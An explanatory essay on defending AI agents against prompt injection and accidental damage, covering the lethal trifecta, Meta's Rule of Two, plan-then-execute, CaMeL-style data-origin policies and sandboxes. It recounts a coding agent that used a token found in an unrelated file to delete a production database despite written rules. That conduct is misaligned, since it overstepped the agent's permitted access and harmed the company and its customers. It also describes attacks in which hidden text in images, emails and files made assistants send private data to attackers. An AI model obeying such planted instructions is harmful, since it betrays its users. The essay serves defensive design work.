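An agent can't do useful work under every limit at once, so its developer has to decide which combinations of access are too dangerous. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against the combination described earlier: private data, untrusted content and external communication. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an agent. If the agent can't communicate externally, for example, a hostile email may still mislead it, but the attacker doesn't receive the data.

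External communication includes email and web requests, such as the web requests that OpenAI's Safe Url check covers. Willison lists 17 cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in mid-2025, in which researchers demonstrated data theft through an AI product. He writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which data could leave.

But a vendor can close routes only in its own product. Someone who connects a mail tool from one company and a web tool from another can recreate the dangerous combination, and Willison advises such users to avoid it entirely. He is sceptical of products that filter out hostile text, because an attacker can keep trying and, in web security, a filter that catches 95% of attacks would count as a failure.

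Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a job needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. It needs supervision, through a person's approval or some other reliable check.

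Property C in Meta's Rule of Two includes changing state as well as communicating externally. The rule therefore covers an agent that follows instructions in a hostile email and deletes the user's invoices, a danger the lethal trifecta doesn't describe because no data leaves.

An agent may also switch properties during a session if it cannot switch back. For example, it could search the web and then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. Even if it had read hostile text on the web, it could no longer send anything out.

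Meta acknowledges that its Rule of Two isn't sufficient protection against an agent's own mistakes. An agent that can access and change a company's systems but receives no untrusted input complies with the rule, and it can still delete a database by mistake.

### An assistant that has to read mail and reply

Suppose a supplier emails to ask where to deliver an order, and the user tells the assistant to find the address in recent emails and reply. This job needs all three properties, because the supplier's email is untrusted, the mailbox is private and the reply goes outside the company.

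Meta tests its rule on a similar assistant, called Email-Bot, and describes a way to remove each property. The last column shows how these methods apply to ordinary office mail.

| What Email-Bot gives up | How | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from new suppliers and customers |
| Private data | It has no access to sensitive data or systems | Replies that draw on earlier emails |
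| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Unattended replies to strangers |

Restricting recipients fails if the attacker is the person the user wants to answer, though it seems the least disruptive choice. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an email whose hidden instructions make the assistant search for more sensitive information and encode it in the reply with non-printing characters. The reply goes to the right person, and the draft looks normal unless the preview marks those characters. Email within the company can also do harm, for instance if the agent is tricked into asking a colleague to ignore a security alert.

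The assistant could instead have access to less private data. To answer the supplier, it needs only the emails about that order, which the harness can select by an order number the user typed. A hostile instruction could then expose only those emails, many of which the supplier may already have. An assistant that arranges meetings could see when the user is free but not what their appointments are. Under Meta's rule, a person should still approve these replies, but a careless approval would reveal far less.

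### Planning before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe with current language models, so they look for designs that stay secure when the model is deceived. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs:

- Action selector: the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
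- Plan-then-execute: the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data.
- Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which the system then combines with the others.
- Dual LLM: one model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools.
- Code-then-execute: the model writes a program that calls tools and passes untrusted text to models without tools.
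- Context minimisation: the software removes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into an action, so hostile text in the prompt can't affect the answer.

To see how plan-then-execute works, suppose the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Before it opens the calendar, the model outputs a plan with two calls:

1. `calendar.read(today)`
2. `email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")`

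The harness saves the plan and makes the first call. One of today's schedule entries contains an instruction to forward the user's password-reset emails to an outside address. The model may treat this instruction as genuine, but the harness runs only the calls in the plan. Those calls don't read the mailbox or email anyone but John Doe. The model fills the blank with the schedule, and the harness sends the email.

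The hostile entry can still alter the message that fills the blank, perhaps by adding a false request for the boss to approve a payment. It can't change the recipient, because the user named him. But when the assistant in the budget-meeting example writes to everyone attending, the addresses come from the calendar entry, so the plan has to leave the recipients blank too. Anyone who can edit the guest list can then add an address.

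The tools in a plan can also be too broad. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still make the agent find sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive.

A fixed plan should not make a mail and calendar assistant much less useful, because the assistant's choice of actions rarely depends on what the messages contain. However, it rules out requests like "do whatever the organiser asks for", in which the user wants the outside text to determine the action. It is also awkward for jobs such as fixing a program, where the result of one command often determines the next.

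### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, also checks what goes into the blanks. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, describes a "privileged" model that plans and a "quarantined" model that handles untrusted text. A request goes through these steps:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program, written in a restricted form of Python. It never reads untrusted data directly.
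2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program has to extract something from untrusted text, such as a date from an email, the quarantined model reads the text and returns a value. It can't call tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. If it computes a new value from old ones, the new value keeps their records.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tool, its arguments and their origins against a policy.

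A policy might allow calendar data to go only to an address the user typed. John Doe's address passes because the user typed it. If the program had taken an address from a calendar entry's description, the interpreter would block the email. An allowlist can't make this distinction because it checks only the address, not where it came from.

These checks can prevent an agent from completing legitimate tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL keeps its two models separate even with the checks off, so this comparison doesn't measure how the separation itself affects task completion.

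Several 2026 successors to CaMeL try to recover the tasks lost to its security checks. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose checks are always on. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and resisted injection in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) presents ELBA, which completed roughly twice as many workplace-chat tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies. ELBA lets a model call tools after reading untrusted text, but restricts which calls go through based on where the data came from.

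*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys other successors. Prudentia plans around the policies in advance, and APPA continues a task in isolated branches after a block. A version called multi-CaMeL lets agents exchange data while keeping it out of the receiving agent's instructions.

The evidence that these policies improve security is weaker than the evidence of their drawbacks. In the comparison of ELBA and CaMeL, every model resisted all 105 attacks even with the policies off, so the test couldn't show whether the policies stopped anything. They would matter most against attacks that get past the model.

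### Limits applied to the calendar theft

In the August 2025 demonstration, hidden text in an uploaded image made Gemini CLI email the user's calendar to a stranger. Only some of these limits would have stopped that email.

| Limit | Would it have stopped the email? | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Connect calendar and mail tools only for jobs that need them | Yes | Reconnecting them for those jobs |
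| A credential that can read the calendar but can't send mail | Yes, if no other tool could send the data | Sending mail by hand |
| Mail only to known addresses | Yes | An extra step for each new contact |
| A credential that expires after an hour | No, if the theft happened within the hour | More frequent logins |
| A sandbox on the user's computer | Probably not, because the data left through Zapier | Some set-up |
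| A cap of ten emails a day | No, one email was enough | Little |
| A plan fixed before the model sees the image | Yes | No actions that depend on what the image shows |
| CaMeL-style checks on the origin of data | Yes, with a suitable policy | Writing policies, and some blocked tasks |

The sandbox row depends on what the sandbox covers. According to Claude Code's documentation, its built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but connected MCP servers run outside it. A sandbox around the whole program would restrict those servers too, but it would still have to allow the Zapier connection.

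The last two rows assume that the harness treats the image as outside data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that plan-then-execute doesn't protect against injections in the user's own prompt, and here the user uploaded the image. A planning model that saw the image could put the theft in the plan, so it should receive only the words the user typed, while a model without tools examines the image.

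Someone asking about a picture could have left the calendar and mail disconnected with almost no inconvenience. A person who uses both all day would find that tiresome. Letting the agent send mail only to known addresses would suit them better, and it would have stopped the attack unless the attacker was already a contact.

### A production database deleted by mistake

Limits on access matter just as much when there is no attacker. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides booking software to car-rental firms, on April 24, 2026. The database was hosted by Railway.

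PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account from the customer's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which took nine seconds. To do this, it used a Railway token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.

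Crane's post includes the agent's later explanation, in which it admits guessing that the deletion would affect only staging. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but the two companies agree on what request it sent. The agent was also subject to written rules against destructive commands, and nothing in the software enforced them.

#### What the credential allowed

The two companies disagree about whether Crane could have used a token with less access. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project or even one environment. He concedes that the set-up process didn't make this choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

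A token limited to staging should have failed when the agent tried to delete a production volume. But Crane may have needed to manage domains in production, and a token limited only to production could still allow the agent to delete volumes there. A token for that job also has to limit which operations the agent can perform. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, he describes only the login system for third-party apps as having granular permissions.

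The agent also shouldn't have been able to find the token. A sandbox that hid files unrelated to the task would have left it with no credential for the deletion.

#### What backups and delays changed

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but the volume was already gone. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and the most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

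Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's April 27 confirmation. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used the API, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and now also delays deleting backups. If the delay had been in place, Crane could have reversed the deletion as soon as he noticed it, instead of waiting days for a recovery that was not guaranteed.

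Delaying a deletion helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. An independent backup helps for longer, and it also covers cases where the agent has a legitimate reason to delete something but picks the wrong thing. The agent's credential should not give it access to the backup, since otherwise one bad call can delete both copies.

### Objections to strict limits

#### Lost usefulness

An agent is of little use if its limits block much of the work people want it to do. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* measured how much work two policies block on AgentDojo. One is from FIDES, a system that, like CaMeL, labels data and restricts where it can go. The other is the researchers' own and is based on where data came from.

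| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in defence alone | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Researchers' policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The FIDES policy completed about half as many tasks as the researchers' policy, and its security advantage was too small to matter much. Which policy an agent uses can therefore matter more to users than whether it has one. The gap between the researchers' policy and the built-in defence narrows from about 21 percentage points to 9 under attack, because attacks disrupt a less protected agent's legitimate work.

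Even so, losing a fifth of all tasks would be too much for many users. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose building agents for particular jobs, so that the limits mostly remove abilities the job doesn't need. For example, a customer-service agent that can look up an order and link to the password settings doesn't need a general mail tool.

#### Policies that are hard to write

People have to write detailed policies for what each tool may do with each kind of data. *SPA* (2026) notes that the security guarantee then depends on people writing every tool's policy correctly and completely. *CaMeLoT* adds that CaMeL evaluates its policies one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the whole job, such as requiring an agent that cancels a meeting to eventually tell everyone who was due to attend.

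The software that enforces a policy can have gaps too. For example, a program might send an email only if the user's bank balance is above a certain amount. The email's text contains no secret, but its arrival reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL blocks the simple version of this leak, but Garby and colleagues found a version it missed, in which a variable reveals that the balance is high by staying unchanged. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when it runs a line that changes the variable because of the balance, so it doesn't mark the variable if that line is skipped.

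Researchers have designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and have proved with a computer that the labels work. This solves the problem of faulty tracking, but a company still has to decide which emails its staff should be able to send. A developer can start by writing rules for the few tools that could do serious harm. A mistake in a written rule is easier to find and correct than an unreliable habit in a model, because anyone can read the rule and test it.

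#### Sandboxes that let data out

A sandbox with a badly chosen list of permitted addresses gives little protection against data theft. Claude Cowork's sandbox had to allow connections to Anthropic's API for the product to work. Anthropic learned from an outside report that a hostile file in the user's folder could exploit this. The file contained instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files in the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the API's address was on the list.

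Anthropic now uses a proxy that accepts only requests with the session's own token, so the attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic recommends treating each permitted address as permission to use everything available there. Email raises the same problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injection can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. Preventing this requires both a sandbox and a check on each tool call, such as CaMeL's.

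A sandbox is safer when combined with narrower access to data, because a misconfigured network rule can leak only what the agent can read. An agent that can open one project folder exposes much less than one that can open the whole disk. Developers should also be wary of components they write themselves. Anthropic found that the established isolation software it used had been dependable, but the proxy it had written itself failed.

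Companies may still hesitate, because strong isolation also makes an agent harder to watch. Claude Cowork ran inside a virtual machine that kept out the software security teams use to monitor employees' computers. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.
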